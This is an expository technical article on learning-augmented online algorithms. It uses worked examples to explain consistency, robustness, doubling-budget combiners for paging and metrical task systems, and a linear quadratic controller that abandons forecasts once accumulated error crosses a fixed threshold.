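# Switching between a worst-case-safe algorithm and an untrusted machine-learned predictor at a fixed threshold

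## What it means to use a prediction safely

An online algorithm must make its decisions one at a time, before the rest of the input has arrived. A cache runs one when it chooses which stored file to drop to make room for another, and so does a data centre that resets its number of active servers every hour. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have designed online algorithms whose results are provably within a fixed factor of the best achievable result on every possible input. Because these algorithms must guard against the worst inputs, they are usually too cautious on ordinary ones.

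A machine-learned predictor often does better than a worst-case-safe algorithm on ordinary inputs, but nothing guarantees that it will. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018), in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, give two reasons for distrust. Training minimises average error, so a model can still do badly on a few outliers. The statistical guarantees of machine learning also hold only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. The field of algorithms with predictions, or learning-augmented algorithms, looks for procedures that perform well with a good predictor and lose only a bounded amount with a bad one. The simplest such procedure follows the predictor until some running quantity, such as its accumulated error, crosses a preset threshold, and then switches to an algorithm with a proven bound. Judging such a safeguard requires a measure of how much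 performance is lost by trusting a bad predictor, and the usual introductory example is the ski rental problem.

### Ski rental and the competitive ratio

A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b. The season will last x days, but the skier does not know x. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, describe a commercial version in which a company must either pay for cloud servers on demand or reserve them for a year.

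Someone who knew x in advance would rent throughout a short season and buy on the first morning of a long one, paying the smaller of b and x. This is the offline optimum, OPT = min{b, x}. An algorithm's competitive ratio is the worst case, over all inputs, of its cost divided by OPT. (For problems with rewards instead of costs, some authors turn the fraction upside down.)

Without a forecast, the best deterministic strategy is the break-even rule, which is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. With b = 10, the skier pays at most 9 + 10 = 19 when the optimum is 10, a ratio of 1.9. In general the ratio is 2 − 1/b, which most papers round to 2. No other purchase day does better. Suppose the skier buys on day t and the season ends that evening, for a total payment of t − 1 + b. If t is below b, the optimum is t and the ratio is 1 + (b − 1)/t, which falls as t rises. If t is above b, the optimum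 stays at b while the total payment keeps growing. Choosing the purchase day at random from a suitable distribution lowers the expected ratio to about 1.58.

### Blind trust

If the skier has a forecast of y days, the obvious plan is to trust it, buying on the first day if y is at least b and renting all season otherwise. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented at a conference in 2018) shows that this plan never costs more than OPT + η, where η = |y − x| is the prediction error, so a perfect forecast gives the optimal cost.

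The prediction error η has no upper limit. If b = 10 and the forecast is 5 days, the skier rents. If the season then lasts 1,000 days, the skier pays 1,000 when the optimum is 10. That ratio of 100 would grow without limit as the season got longer. The opposite mistake is much less costly. A skier who buys for 10 and goes home after one day pays ten times the optimum, which is the worst possible ratio for this mistake when b = 10, because the skier pays the purchase price only once instead of paying rent every day.

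Caching has the same problem. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii consider a cache with two slots and three items, which always evicts the item whose next request is predicted to be furthest in the future. If the predictor keeps predicting that one item will return in two steps, that item is never evicted, and the other two replace each other in the second slot at every request. The competitive ratio then grows in proportion to the predictor's error relative to the optimum. A simple fix, evicting any item whose predicted return time has already passed, fails in the same way on a slightly larger example.

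### A rule with a caution parameter

Kumar and colleagues fix the ski-rental plan by adding a parameter κ between 0 and 1 (λ in the paper). If the forecast is at least b, the skier buys at the start of day κb, rounded up. If the forecast is below b, the skier rents until the start of day b/κ, rounded up, and then buys. A smaller κ means more trust in the forecast. At κ = 1, the skier buys on day b in both cases, which is the break-even rule.

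The skier's cost divided by OPT is then at most

min{ (1 + κ)/κ , (1 + κ) + η/((1 − κ)·OPT) }.

The term (1 + κ)/κ, which does not contain η, comes from the two worst mistakes. After a long forecast, the season may end on the day of purchase, when the skier has paid roughly κb in rent plus b for the skis and the optimum is κb. After a short forecast, the season may run past day b/κ, when the skier has paid roughly b/κ + b and the optimum is b. Both ratios of cost to optimum are 1 + 1/κ, which is why a single parameter can set both purchase dates. The 1 + κ in the other term comes from a correct long forecast, when the skier pays κb in rent before buying but the optimum is to buy immediately for b.

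With κ = 0.5 and b = 10, the skier buys on day 5 after a long forecast and on day 20 after a short one. The 1,000-day season that followed a forecast of 5 days now costs 19 + 10 = 29 instead of 1,000, a ratio of 2.9, which is within the bound of 3. When a long forecast is correct, the skier pays 4 + 10 = 14 against an optimum of 10, a ratio of 1.4, which is within the bound of 1.5. Blind trust would have cost 10, so the protection costs the skier 4 whenever a long forecast is right.

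### Consistency, robustness and smoothness

These numbers illustrate the three standard measures. Consistency is the ratio an algorithm guarantees when the prediction is perfect, here 1 + κ = 1.5. Robustness is the ratio it guarantees for any prediction, however bad, here 1 + 1/κ = 3. Smoothness means that the guarantee worsens gradually as the error grows, as it does here through the term containing η. When OPT is 10, the bound is 1.5 + η/5 for errors up to 7.5 days and 3 for larger errors. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, later tightened the analysis of the same rule, replacing the factor 1/(1 − κ) on the error with 1 + κ. The bound then becomes 1.5 + 0.15η and does not reach 3 until the error is 10 days.

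Older papers use some of these terms differently. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, who introduced the framework, used "robust" for graceful degradation (smoothness) and "competitive" for what is now called robustness. The two properties are different. In ski rental, blindly trusting the prediction is perfectly consistent and smooth, since its ratio is at most 1 + η/OPT, but it is not robust in the current sense.

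Wei and Zhang prove that, for large b, no deterministic rule with consistency 1.5 can have robustness well below 3. Suppose the forecast is for a very long season. To stay within a factor of 1 + κ of the optimum if the forecast is right, the skier must buy by about day κb. If the season instead ends on the purchase day, the skier pays at least 1 + (b − 1)/(κb + 1) times the optimum, a factor that approaches 1 + 1/κ as b grows. The skier cannot avoid this risk, because on the purchase day a season about to end looks the same as a long one. Randomising the purchase day improves the trade-off. At κ = 0.5 and large b, Kumar and colleagues' randomised rule has consistency of about 1.27 and robustness of about 2.54 in expected cost, and Wei and Zhang show that this trade-off is also optimal.

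### What a pair of ratios leaves out

Consistency measures how well a rule performs when predictions are perfect, and robustness measures how well it performs when they are as bad as possible. Real predictions mostly fall between these extremes, where two rules with nearly the same consistency and robustness can perform quite differently.

*Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) studies a ski-rental rule that needs only one bit of advice, which predicts whether the season will be shorter than b days. If the bit indicates a short season, the skier follows the break-even rule and buys on day b. Otherwise the skier buys on an earlier day k. The rule has consistency 1 + (k − 1)/b and robustness 1 + (b − 1)/k, and no deterministic rule can improve one figure without worsening the other, even for small b. With b = 10 and k = 5, the pair is (1.4, 2.8).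 For the same b, the κ = 0.5 rule has exact worst cases of 1.4 and 2.9, so the one-bit rule is slightly better by these measures. Because they are worst cases, they don't show how the two rules' costs compare in a particular season.

| Forecast → actual season (days) | Optimum | Blind trust | Break-even | κ = 0.5 | One bit, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 → 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 19 | 14 | 14 |
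| 9 → 10 | 10 | 10 | 19 | 10 | 19 |
| 5 → 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 19 | 29 | 19 |
| 1,000 → 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 14 | 14 |

A forecast that is wrong by a single day, 9 instead of 10, nearly doubles the cost under the one-bit rule and adds nothing to the cost under the κ rule. When the forecast is far too short, the one-bit rule costs less. Benomar and Perchet define a family of rules between these two by varying the late purchase date from b to b/κ. They prove that every rule in the family has consistency 1 + κ and robustness 1 + 1/κ, while the sensitivity to error varies. They also find that the smoothest rule does worse on average if the forecast falls on the correct side of b with some fixed probability of at least one half.

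Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, score an algorithm's whole curve of performance against prediction error. They measure how far it lies from the curve of an ideal algorithm that knows the input but must respect the same robustness limit. In some other problems, algorithms with the best possible trade-off between consistency and robustness are brittle, and their performance drops to the robustness bound at the slightest error. Consistency and robustness are also coarse measures because each is a worst case over all possible forecasts. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, compute both ratios separately for each forecast value and show that the κ rule is then no longer the best available.

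Consistency has two definitions, so a consistency figure means little unless the benchmark is known. Kumar and colleagues compare the algorithm with the offline optimum on inputs where the prediction is exact. *The Primal-Dual method for Learning Augmented Algorithms* (Bamas, Maggiori and Svensson, 2020) compares it with the cost of blindly following the prediction, on every input. In ski rental that cost is b after a long forecast and x after a short one. When the prediction is perfect and following it is optimal, the two benchmarks coincide, so a guarantee relative to the advice implies one relative to the optimum. The κ rule has a guarantee of the first kind, since it stays within a factor of 1 + κ of the cost of following the advice on every input. A guarantee relative to the optimum does not imply one relative to the advice. The one-bit rule has a consistency of 1.4 against the optimum,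 but its ratio against the advice is 1.9 when a season forecast at 9 days lasts 10.

### Adjusting, switching and blending

Kumar and colleagues obtained their guarantee by changing the purchase date in a classical algorithm. Adjusting an algorithm's parameter this way can give tight results, but each problem needs its own algorithm and proof.

Switching combines a predictor that has no guarantee with a robust algorithm that ignores the predictor and has a proven competitive ratio, and it doesn't require knowing how either works. Christianson, Handina and Wierman (2022), in *Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with Black-Box Advice*, define a switching algorithm as one whose decision at every step is the decision of one of the two. The fixed-threshold controller of 2021 is of this type. Switching is appealing because the guarantees multiply. If the combination's cost is always at most c times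 the predictor's and at most r times the robust algorithm's, and the robust algorithm has competitive ratio C, then the combination has consistency c, measured against the advice, and robustness rC.

Blending takes a weighted average of the two decisions. Suppose a predictor calls for 100 active servers and a robust algorithm calls for 60. A switching policy runs either 100 or 60, while a blend with trust weight λ = 0.75 runs 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 90. A higher λ means more trust in the predictor, up to full trust at λ = 1, whereas a higher κ means less. Blending only works when the decisions can be averaged, which rules out a choice such as whether to buy skis.

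Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, that choosing between the two algorithms with a single coin toss at the start gives no protection. If the skier tosses a fair coin to choose between blind trust and the break-even rule, the 1,000-day season still has an expected cost of 509.5, against an optimum of 10. A fixed blending weight has the same weakness when the predictor's decisions can be arbitrarily bad. Protection requires a decision that responds to what has happened so far, such as the skier's decision to stop renting on day 20.

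Abandoning a prediction partway through can carry a penalty, which researchers call the movement cost. A skier who stops trusting the forecast can simply buy skis, but a data centre that goes from 100 running servers to 60 must shut down 40 machines, and may have to restart them if it later returns to the predictor. A switching policy incurs the movement cost for the full distance between the two algorithms' decisions each time it switches, while a policy that blends the decisions can move only part of the way.

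## Combining two algorithms by comparing their costs, 1991 to 2020

Methods for switching between algorithms are older than machine-learned advice. In the early 1990s, researchers often had several online algorithms for the same problem, each good on different inputs. They wanted a single algorithm whose cost would always be close to that of the best one, without knowing at the start which one that would be. The same difficulty arises in a simpler puzzle about searching a line, and the solution to that puzzle is the source of the factor of 9 that appears in much of this work.

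### Searching a line

A person on a long straight road is looking for a gate at least 1 unit away. The person doesn't know its distance or direction, and will notice it only on reaching it. Walking only one way fails if the gate is the other way, so the person must choose how far to go before each turn.

According to *Competitive Online Searching for a Ray in the Plane*, Gal and, independently, Baeza-Yates and colleagues introduced the doubling strategy. In this strategy, a person walks 1 unit to the right and returns, then 2 units to the left and returns, then 4 to the right, and so on. Baeza-Yates, Culberson and Rawlins published their analysis in 1993.

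Suppose more generally that each turning point is γ times as far out as the previous one. The worst place for the gate is just beyond a turning point, at a distance slightly greater than γⁿ. The person turns back just short of it, walks out to γⁿ⁺¹ on the other side, returns, and only then reaches the gate. The round trips add up to 2(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁺¹), which is less than 2γⁿ⁺²/(γ − 1), and the last walk adds γⁿ. Dividing by the distance to the gate gives a ratio of

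1 + 2γ²/(γ − 1).

The formula reaches its minimum, 9, at γ = 2. A smaller γ means covering more of the same ground again, and a larger one means longer trips in the wrong direction. Both γ = 1.5 and γ = 3 give 10. With doubling, reaching a gate just past 4 on the right requires walking about 2(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) + 4 = 34, a ratio of about 8.5, and the ratio approaches 9 for gates further out. No deterministic strategy can guarantee a ratio below 9.

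### From distances to budgets

Two algorithms can take the place of the two directions. P follows a predictor, and R is robust. A combined algorithm can simulate both from the same starting state on the same input and track the total cost each would have incurred. Only one of them controls the real system at any time. The combined algorithm follows P until P's simulated cost reaches a budget of 1, switches to R until R's simulated cost reaches 2, returns to P until P's reaches 4, and continues to alternate, doubling the budget each time. If an algorithm has already exceeded its new budget, the combined algorithm skips that algorithm's turn.

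When the combined algorithm switches from P to R, the real system must move from P's state to R's. If movement costs the same in both directions, this move costs no more than returning to the common starting state and then going to R's state. P's simulated cost so far covers the first leg and R's covers the second, so the switch costs at most the sum of the two. The walk back through the starting point in the line search corresponds to this move.

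In the following run, the predictor does well at first and then fails.

| Followed | Budget | Simulated cost of P and R at the end | Paid while following | Crossing, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 2 | 2 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| P | 4 | 4 and 3 | 2 | 4 |
| R | 8 | 50 and 6 (input ends) | 3 | 7 |

The combined algorithm incurs a cost of 7 while following and at most 13 for crossings. Its total of at most 20 is about 3.3 times R's cost of 6, while P alone would have cost 50.

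When one algorithm has used up a budget of B, the combined algorithm crosses to the other, which has a simulated cost of c and receives a budget of γB. The crossing costs at most B + c, and following the other algorithm until it uses up its budget costs γB − c. The c cancels, so the turn costs at most B + γB. Over all turns, the ratio of the total cost to the cheaper algorithm's cost is greatest when the cheaper algorithm is being followed and has just exceeded the budget of its previous turn. The ratio is then 1 + 2γ²/(γ − 1), the same as on the line, and γ = 2 again gives 9.

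Most of this factor comes from movement. If crossings had zero cost, the combined algorithm would incur each unit of either algorithm's simulated cost at most once, and the ratio would be at most 1 + γ. This bound is 3 with doubling and approaches 2 as γ approaches 1.

### Paging and moving servers

In caching, also called paging, a combination can reach this factor of 2. In *Competitive Paging Algorithms*, Fiat, Karp, Luby and colleagues (1991) show how to combine two given algorithms into one that has at most c₁ times as many misses as the first and at most c₂ times as many as the second, up to an additive constant. They prove that this is possible for every pair of algorithms exactly when 1/c₁ + 1/c₂ ≤ 1. Both factors can therefore be 2, or one can be 1.5 and the other 3. The best pairs have the form 1 + δ and 1 + 1/δ, the same trade-off as in the ski-rental rule with parameter κ.

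The combined algorithm repeats individual evictions made by the two simulated algorithms, rather than copying either one's whole cache. Suppose the real cache lacks a requested item. Each simulated cache contains that item once its algorithm has served the request, and all the caches are the same size. The real cache must therefore hold an item that the first algorithm has already evicted, and an item that the second has already evicted. At each miss, the combined algorithm can choose which algorithm's eviction to repeat. If it alternates, each algorithm has always made at least half as many evictions as the combined algorithm, rounded down.

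A small example shows why the combined algorithm's factors against the two given algorithms cannot both be below 2. A cache holds three of four items. One algorithm always keeps items 2 and 4 and swaps items 1 and 3 in the remaining slot, while the other keeps 1 and 3 and swaps 2 and 4. An adversary can always request the item missing from the combined algorithm's cache, so the combined algorithm misses every time. At most one of the two given algorithms misses on any request, so the better one has at most half as many misses as the combined algorithm.

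This method relies on every replacement having the same cost. In the k-server problem, k vehicles serve requests at points on a map, and the cost is the total distance they travel. A misplaced vehicle may be far from where it should be, and *Competitive Paging Algorithms* leaves open whether the method extends to such problems. Fiat, Rabani and Ravid introduced the budget method in *Competitive k-server algorithms*, presented in 1990 and published in full in 1994. They gave deterministic algorithms with a bounded competitive ratio for any number of vehicles on any map, though the ratio grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

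### Choosing at random by weights

Caching and the k-server problem are both special cases of the metrical task system. Such a system has a set of states, a distance between every two states, and a starting state x₀. At each step t a cost function ℓₜ arrives, giving the cost of being in each state during that step. The algorithm sees ℓₜ, chooses a state xₜ, and pays

dist(xₜ₋₁, xₜ) + ℓₜ(xₜ).

In a data centre, the state could be the number of active servers, ℓₜ the cost of energy and delay during that hour, and the distance the cost of starting and stopping machines. In caching, the state is the cache's contents, and ℓₜ is infinite for every state that lacks the requested item. The best deterministic competitive ratio for a general system with n states is 2n − 1, so good predictions are valuable when n is large.

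Blum and Burch (1997), in *On-Line Learning and the Metrical Task System Problem*, combine algorithms for this problem by choosing among them at random. The probability of following each algorithm depends on a weight that shrinks as its simulated cost grows. The probabilities therefore change as the costs grow, unlike with a single coin toss at the start.

Blum and Burch move only as much probability as the new weights require, because choosing an algorithm afresh at random at every step would make the system switch frequently. Suppose the probabilities of following two algorithms change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6. A system following the second algorithm stays with it, while one following the first switches with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The overall probability of a switch is then 0.1, so the expected switching cost is at most 0.1 × D, where D is the diameter of the space, the greatest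 distance between any two states.

### Forecasts and an early switch in caching

None of the work described above involved a predictor. Mahdian, Nazerzadeh and Saberi (2012), in *Online Optimization with Uncertain Information*, building on a 2007 conference paper, combined a worst-case algorithm with an optimistic one that performs very well when a forecast is right. A parameter sets how much the combined competitive ratio favours one or the other. They applied the idea to several problems, including facility location and load balancing, but each needed its own combination. Their guarantees depend on the optimistic algorithm's performance and do not include a measure of prediction error.

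Lykouris and Vassilvitskii brought switching to machine-learned advice, with two rules for caching. One treats both algorithms as black boxes and compares their simulated misses with each other instead of with a budget. It follows one algorithm until that algorithm has twice as many simulated misses as the other, then switches, and switches back when the situation is reversed. After a switch, the real cache exchanges its contents gradually, which adds at most one extra miss per item. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii prove that the total is at most 9 times the misses of either algorithm. For caching alone, the 1991 construction already gives a factor of 2. The newer rule is more general, because it works wherever the cost of switching has a suitable bound, as in the k-server problem.

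The other rule uses a threshold fixed in advance. It modifies the marking algorithm from *Competitive Paging Algorithms*, which divides the requests into phases. The marking algorithm marks each requested item and, at a miss, evicts a random unmarked item. If a miss occurs when all k items in the cache are marked, it erases the marks and starts a new phase. Its expected number of misses is at most 2Hₖ times the optimum, where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows like the logarithm of k.

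Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's version, Predictive Marker, at first evicts the unmarked item predicted to return last. If that item returns during the same phase, the eviction was a mistake, and the algorithm must evict another item to make room for it. That second item may also return, and so on, producing a chain of evictions. Once a chain is longer than Hₖ, the algorithm evicts at random for the rest of that chain. With k = 100, Hₖ is about 5.2, so the algorithm uses the predictor for only the first five evictions in a chain.

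Random evictions add at most another Hₖ misses to a chain in expectation, so the competitive ratio never exceeds 4Hₖ, twice the bound for the marking algorithm alone. When predictions are better, the bound is lower and grows with the square root of the prediction error relative to the optimum. Setting the threshold to aHₖ limits the expected chain length to (1 + a)Hₖ but multiplies the error term by (1 + a)/a. A lower threshold therefore protects better against a bad predictor but makes less use of a fairly good one.

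Because the count starts again with each chain, a run of bad predictions has no effect beyond its own phase. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's experiments did not test the switch, because they set the threshold to k and the algorithm never resorted to random evictions. With an off-the-shelf predictor on location check-ins from the social network BrightKite, the algorithm had 1.266 times as many misses as the optimum, while blindly following the same predictor gave 2.049 times as many. The restriction to unmarked items must account for that difference. Rohatgi, in *Near-Optimal Bounds for Online Caching with Machine Learned Advice* (2019), improved how the bound depends on the error and proved that little further improvement is possible.

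### Two combiners for any metrical task system

*Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues, 2020) uses the budget method and the random weights to add a predictor to any metrical task system. The predictor suggests a state pₜ at each step, not the time at which an item will return. Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues show that return times give too little information for some problems. When items have different loading costs, no algorithm can achieve a ratio better than order log k even with perfectly accurate return times, and algorithms without predictions already achieve that ratio.

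The prediction error η is the sum of the distances between the predicted states and those of a good offline solution. A small error does not ensure a small cost. If the optimum runs 99 servers and the prediction is 100, the error at that step is only 1, but the hundredth server might overload the power supply. Antoniadis and colleagues therefore use a policy called Follow the Prediction, which chooses the state x that minimises ℓₜ(x) + 2·dist(x, pₜ) at each step. It leaves the predicted state pₜ only when that lowers the cost ℓₜ by at least twice the distance between the two states. They prove that the policy has cost at most OPT + 4η by replacing the states of the optimal solution one at a time with the policy's. By the triangle inequality and the choice of x, each replacement adds at most four times the error at that step.

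The deterministic combiner applies doubling budgets to Follow the Prediction and a fallback with competitive ratio C. Its own ratio is at most

9 · min{C, 1 + 4η/OPT},

which makes it 9-consistent, 9C-robust and smooth. The method also works with more than two algorithms, but the factor rises to 14.5 for three and keeps growing roughly in proportion to their number.

A consistency of 9 is weak, and the combination improves on the fallback's guarantee only if C is greater than 9. It would be pointless in ski rental, where the break-even rule already has a ratio of 2. For a deterministic cache with 100 slots, where C = 100, its guaranteed ratio is 9 if the predictions are perfect and 900 if they are useless.

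The randomised combiner uses Blum and Burch's weights. Its expected cost is at most

(1 + ε) · (cost of the cheaper algorithm) + O(D/ε),

where the designer chooses ε, and O(D/ε) stands for a constant multiple of D/ε. On long inputs this is far better than a factor of 9. Take D = 10 and ε = 0.1, and suppose for illustration that the constant is 1, so that the additive term is 100. If the cheaper algorithm costs 10,000, the bound is 11,100, a ratio of 1.11. If it costs 20, the bound is 122, a ratio of about 6. The combiner starts without knowing which algorithm is better, and a short input may end before the weights have changed much. A smaller ε improves the ratio on long inputs but increases the additive term, and in a space with unlimited distances the guarantee is empty.

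### How the combiners performed

Antoniadis and colleagues tested the randomised combiner on the same BrightKite data, with 10 cache slots, and on bike trips from New York's CitiBike scheme, with 100 slots. The marking algorithm was the fallback. The predictor PLECO is a published model of how people repeat their choices. The other predictor, POPU, assumes that an item that made up a fraction p of past requests will return after 1/p steps. The table gives total misses divided by the optimal number. LRU, the usual practical rule, evicts the least recently used item.

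| Algorithm | BrightKite, PLECO | BrightKite, POPU | CitiBike, PLECO | CitiBike, POPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRU (no predictor) | 1.291 | 1.291 | 1.848 | 1.848 |
| Marking algorithm (no predictor) | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.861 | 1.861 |
| Follow the Prediction | 2.081 | 1.707 | 2.277 | 1.739 |
| Randomised combiner | 1.351 | 1.316 | 1.885 | 1.831 |
| Trust&Doubt | 1.292 | 1.274 | 1.847 | 1.774 |

The combiner protected against PLECO's poor predictions, staying within 1.5% of the marking algorithm. But it gained little from a good predictor. On the bike-trip data, following POPU would have lowered the ratio from 1.861 to 1.739, and the combiner achieved only about a quarter of that reduction. The additive term may explain the shortfall. The tests used ε = 0.01, and a cache with 100 slots has a diameter of 100, so D/ε is 10,000, while each sequence contained only 25,000 requests. The theorem's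 guarantee is very weak at this scale, so the evidence for the combiner's safety comes from the measurements.

The deterministic combiner shows a similar gap between proof and practice. A growth factor of γ = 1.01 worked best in the tests, although its proven ratio is about 205 instead of 9. Such a small factor keeps the system close to whichever algorithm has had the lower cost so far. It is risky only if each switch between algorithms costs nearly as much as the proof allows, which evidently did not happen in these tests.

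Antoniadis and colleagues also tried both combiners on a two-state problem, in which an ice cream machine makes vanilla or chocolate and each order costs twice as much in the wrong mode. The deterministic combiner did about as well as the better of its two components, and the randomised one did better still, even with completely random predictions. This is weak evidence of robustness, because no policy for this problem can cost more than three times the optimum. A vanilla order costs 1 in the right mode and at most 3 in the wrong one, including the cost of changing mode, while a chocolate order costs 2 in the right mode and at most 5 in the wrong one.

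Antoniadis and colleagues designed Trust&Doubt, in the last row of the table, specifically for caching. It follows the predictor's advice to evict an item and, if that item is requested again too soon, ignores the advice for the rest of an interval before trying again. The first interval lasts for one newly requested item, and each failure doubles the length of the next. A phase contains only k different items, so the predictor can fail only about log₂ k times per slot before the phase ends. The competitive ratio grows with the logarithm of the error and is at most order log k.

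Antoniadis and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this logarithmic dependence in every metrical task system. Their proof uses a system whose states are all equally far apart. An adversary repeatedly makes the algorithm's current state infinitely costly, while someone who knew the input could move once to a state that stays free. If the useful prediction comes only at the end, the algorithm's cost must grow in proportion to the error, up to the ratio achievable without predictions.

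### Why the budgets have to grow

The deterministic combiner's budgets have no upper limit, because costs accumulate even when every prediction is right. If P had a single budget of 8 for the whole run, the combiner would stop following P on every input whose optimal cost exceeded 8, even with perfect predictions. Growing budgets let the combiner return to P after a bad start, if R's cost has since grown large too. In the run traced earlier, P's simulated cost had reached 50 by the end. If the input had continued, the combiner would have skipped P's next budget of 16 and kept following R until R's cost reached 32.

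Switching at a fixed threshold requires a quantity that stays near zero for as long as the predictions are good, so the algorithm can track accumulated prediction error but not accumulated cost.

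## A controller that stops trusting predictions at a fixed error, 2021

*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that adds up its predictor's errors and permanently stops using the predictor once the total reaches a preset threshold σ. The paper was the first to study consistency and robustness in control, where each decision changes the starting state for the next, so one mistake can affect many later steps.

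### The control problem

Linear quadratic control is the standard model for keeping a system near a target. At step t the system has a state xₜ, which measures its distance from the target. The controller chooses an action uₜ, an outside disturbance wₜ pushes the system, and the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + wₜ.

A and B are known matrices, or single numbers if the state and the action are single quantities. Over a run of T steps the controller pays

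Σ (xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ) + x_TᵀPx_T.

Q sets the penalty for deviating from the target, and R sets the penalty for acting. The last term penalizes any deviation that remains at the end. One of Li and colleagues' test cases is a charging station for electric cars. The state is the level of the station's batteries relative to a set value, the action is the energy the station buys, and the disturbance is the demand from arriving cars.

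At the start, the controller receives a forecast ŵₜ of every disturbance wₜ. It learns the true wₜ only after choosing uₜ, and an adversary may choose wₜ in response to everything the controller has done so far. Li and colleagues assume that disturbances and forecasts both have a maximum size.

A room with a thermostat is a simple example. Let x be the degrees above the target temperature, u the heating in an hour (negative for cooling), and w the warming from sunshine, with A = B = Q = R = 1. Suppose first that there is no sunshine, and let Px² be the lowest total cost of correcting a deviation of x. The best action minimises u² + P(x + u)², which gives u = −Kx with K = P/(1 + P). Substituting this back gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² = P + 1, so P ≈ 1.618 and K ≈ 0.618. Each hour the controller removes about 62% of the deviation and leaves a fraction F = 1 − K ≈ 0.382.

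In larger systems, P is a matrix that solves the corresponding discrete algebraic Riccati equation, and F = A − BK. Repeated multiplication by F still shrinks any deviation towards zero at a geometric rate. The guarantee for the threshold rule depends on this.

### Ignoring the forecasts or trusting them

Li and colleagues start from two existing policies. One is u = −Kx, which ignores the forecasts and reacts only to deviations that have already occurred. The other plans at every step as if all the remaining forecasts were correct:

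uₜ = −Kxₜ − (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹Bᵀ · Σ (Fᵀ)^(τ−t) P ŵ_τ,

where the sum runs over the steps τ from t to the end. In the room this becomes

uₜ = −0.618xₜ − 0.618(ŵₜ + 0.382ŵₜ₊₁ + 0.146ŵₜ₊₂ + …),

so the forecast for the coming hour counts most and distant forecasts hardly matter.

Suppose the sun warms the room by one degree every hour, so w = 1 throughout. Once the temperature settles, the cooling must offset the sun, so every policy ends up with u = −1. The policies differ only in the temperature at which the room settles.

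| Policy | Settled deviation (degrees) | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting perfect forecasts (the optimum) | 0 | 1 |
| Trusting forecasts 25% too high | −0.40 | 1.164 |
| Ignoring forecasts | 1.62 | 3.618 |

The policy that ignores forecasts cools only in response to warmth, so the room has to stay 1.618 degrees too warm to produce one degree of cooling. A forecast that is 25% too high makes the room slightly too cold, which costs much less. In general, if every forecast is wrong by e, the room settles e/0.618 degrees off target and the cost per step is 1 + 2.618e². This stays below 3.618 as long as e is between −1 and 1. Even a forecast that is 90% too high is better than none. Beyond that range the cost of trust has no upper limit, and with e = 5 it is about 66 per step. (All these figures leave out the short adjustment periods at the start and end of a run.)

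The same numbers follow from a general formula that Li and colleagues take from Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information*. A controller that trusts its forecasts throughout pays exactly

Σ ψₜᵀHψₜ

more than the optimum, where H = B(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹Bᵀ and ψₜ = Σ (Fᵀ)^(τ−t) P (w_τ − ŵ_τ), the sum of the current and future forecast errors with distant ones discounted. In the room, H is 0.382, and a constant error of e makes ψ equal to 2.618e in size. The extra cost per step is then 0.382 × (2.618e)² = 2.618e².

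### The choice of fallback

When the threshold rule stops using the forecasts, it switches to the online controller with the smallest possible competitive ratio, which Li and colleagues call C_min. They show that C_min is finite but do not construct the controller. Goel and Hassibi (2021) construct it for linear quadratic systems in *Competitive Control*, using an artificial system with twice as many dimensions, in which minimising the ratio becomes a standard robust control problem. For a linearised model of a Boeing 747, they obtain a ratio of 1.77, which means the controller's cost is at most 77% above the offline optimum.

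*Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control* (Sabag, Lale and Hassibi, 2022) gives an explicit formula for C_min and proves that u = −Kx achieves it when the state, the action and the disturbance are single numbers. For the room, the formula gives 1 + P² = 3.618. This is also the controller's ratio under steady sunshine, so no input gives it a higher ratio. A controller that inferred the sunshine from the past few hours would do much better under steady sunshine, but its ratio would be at least 3.618 on some other input.

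In larger systems, u = −Kx can be a poor fallback. For one aircraft model, Sabag and colleagues compute a competitive ratio of 795 for u = −Kx and 7.7 for the online controller that minimises the ratio. For a helicopter model, the figures are 679 and 11.8. However, under random noise, the aircraft's average cost is 63% higher with the controller that minimises the ratio. Choosing u = −Kx because it is familiar may therefore give a far weaker guarantee than C_min.

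### The algorithm line by line

The controller keeps a running total δ of the forecast errors and works as follows.

1. Before the first step, set δ = 0.
2. At each step, compare δ with σ. If δ is below σ, take the action that trusts the forecasts. Otherwise, take the fallback's action.
3. Let the disturbance act, and observe the new state.
4. Add ‖ŵₜ − wₜ‖, the size of the latest forecast error, to δ, and return to line 2.

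The controller doesn't need a separate sensor for the disturbance, because it can compute wₜ as xₜ₊₁ − Axₜ − Buₜ. It needs the predictor's forecasts but no information about how the predictor makes them. Since δ never falls, the switch to the fallback is permanent. With σ = 10 and forecasts that are always 0.25 too high, δ reaches 10 after 40 steps and triggers the switch.

The controller acts on each forecast one step before the test in line 2 can check it, so even a tiny σ cannot prevent the first bad action.

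### Why the guarantee holds

Li and colleagues prove that for some σ > 0 the algorithm is 1-consistent and (C_min + o(1))-robust, where o(1) goes to zero as the number of steps T grows. It is 1-consistent because, if every forecast is exact, δ stays at zero, the controller never switches, and its actions are optimal.

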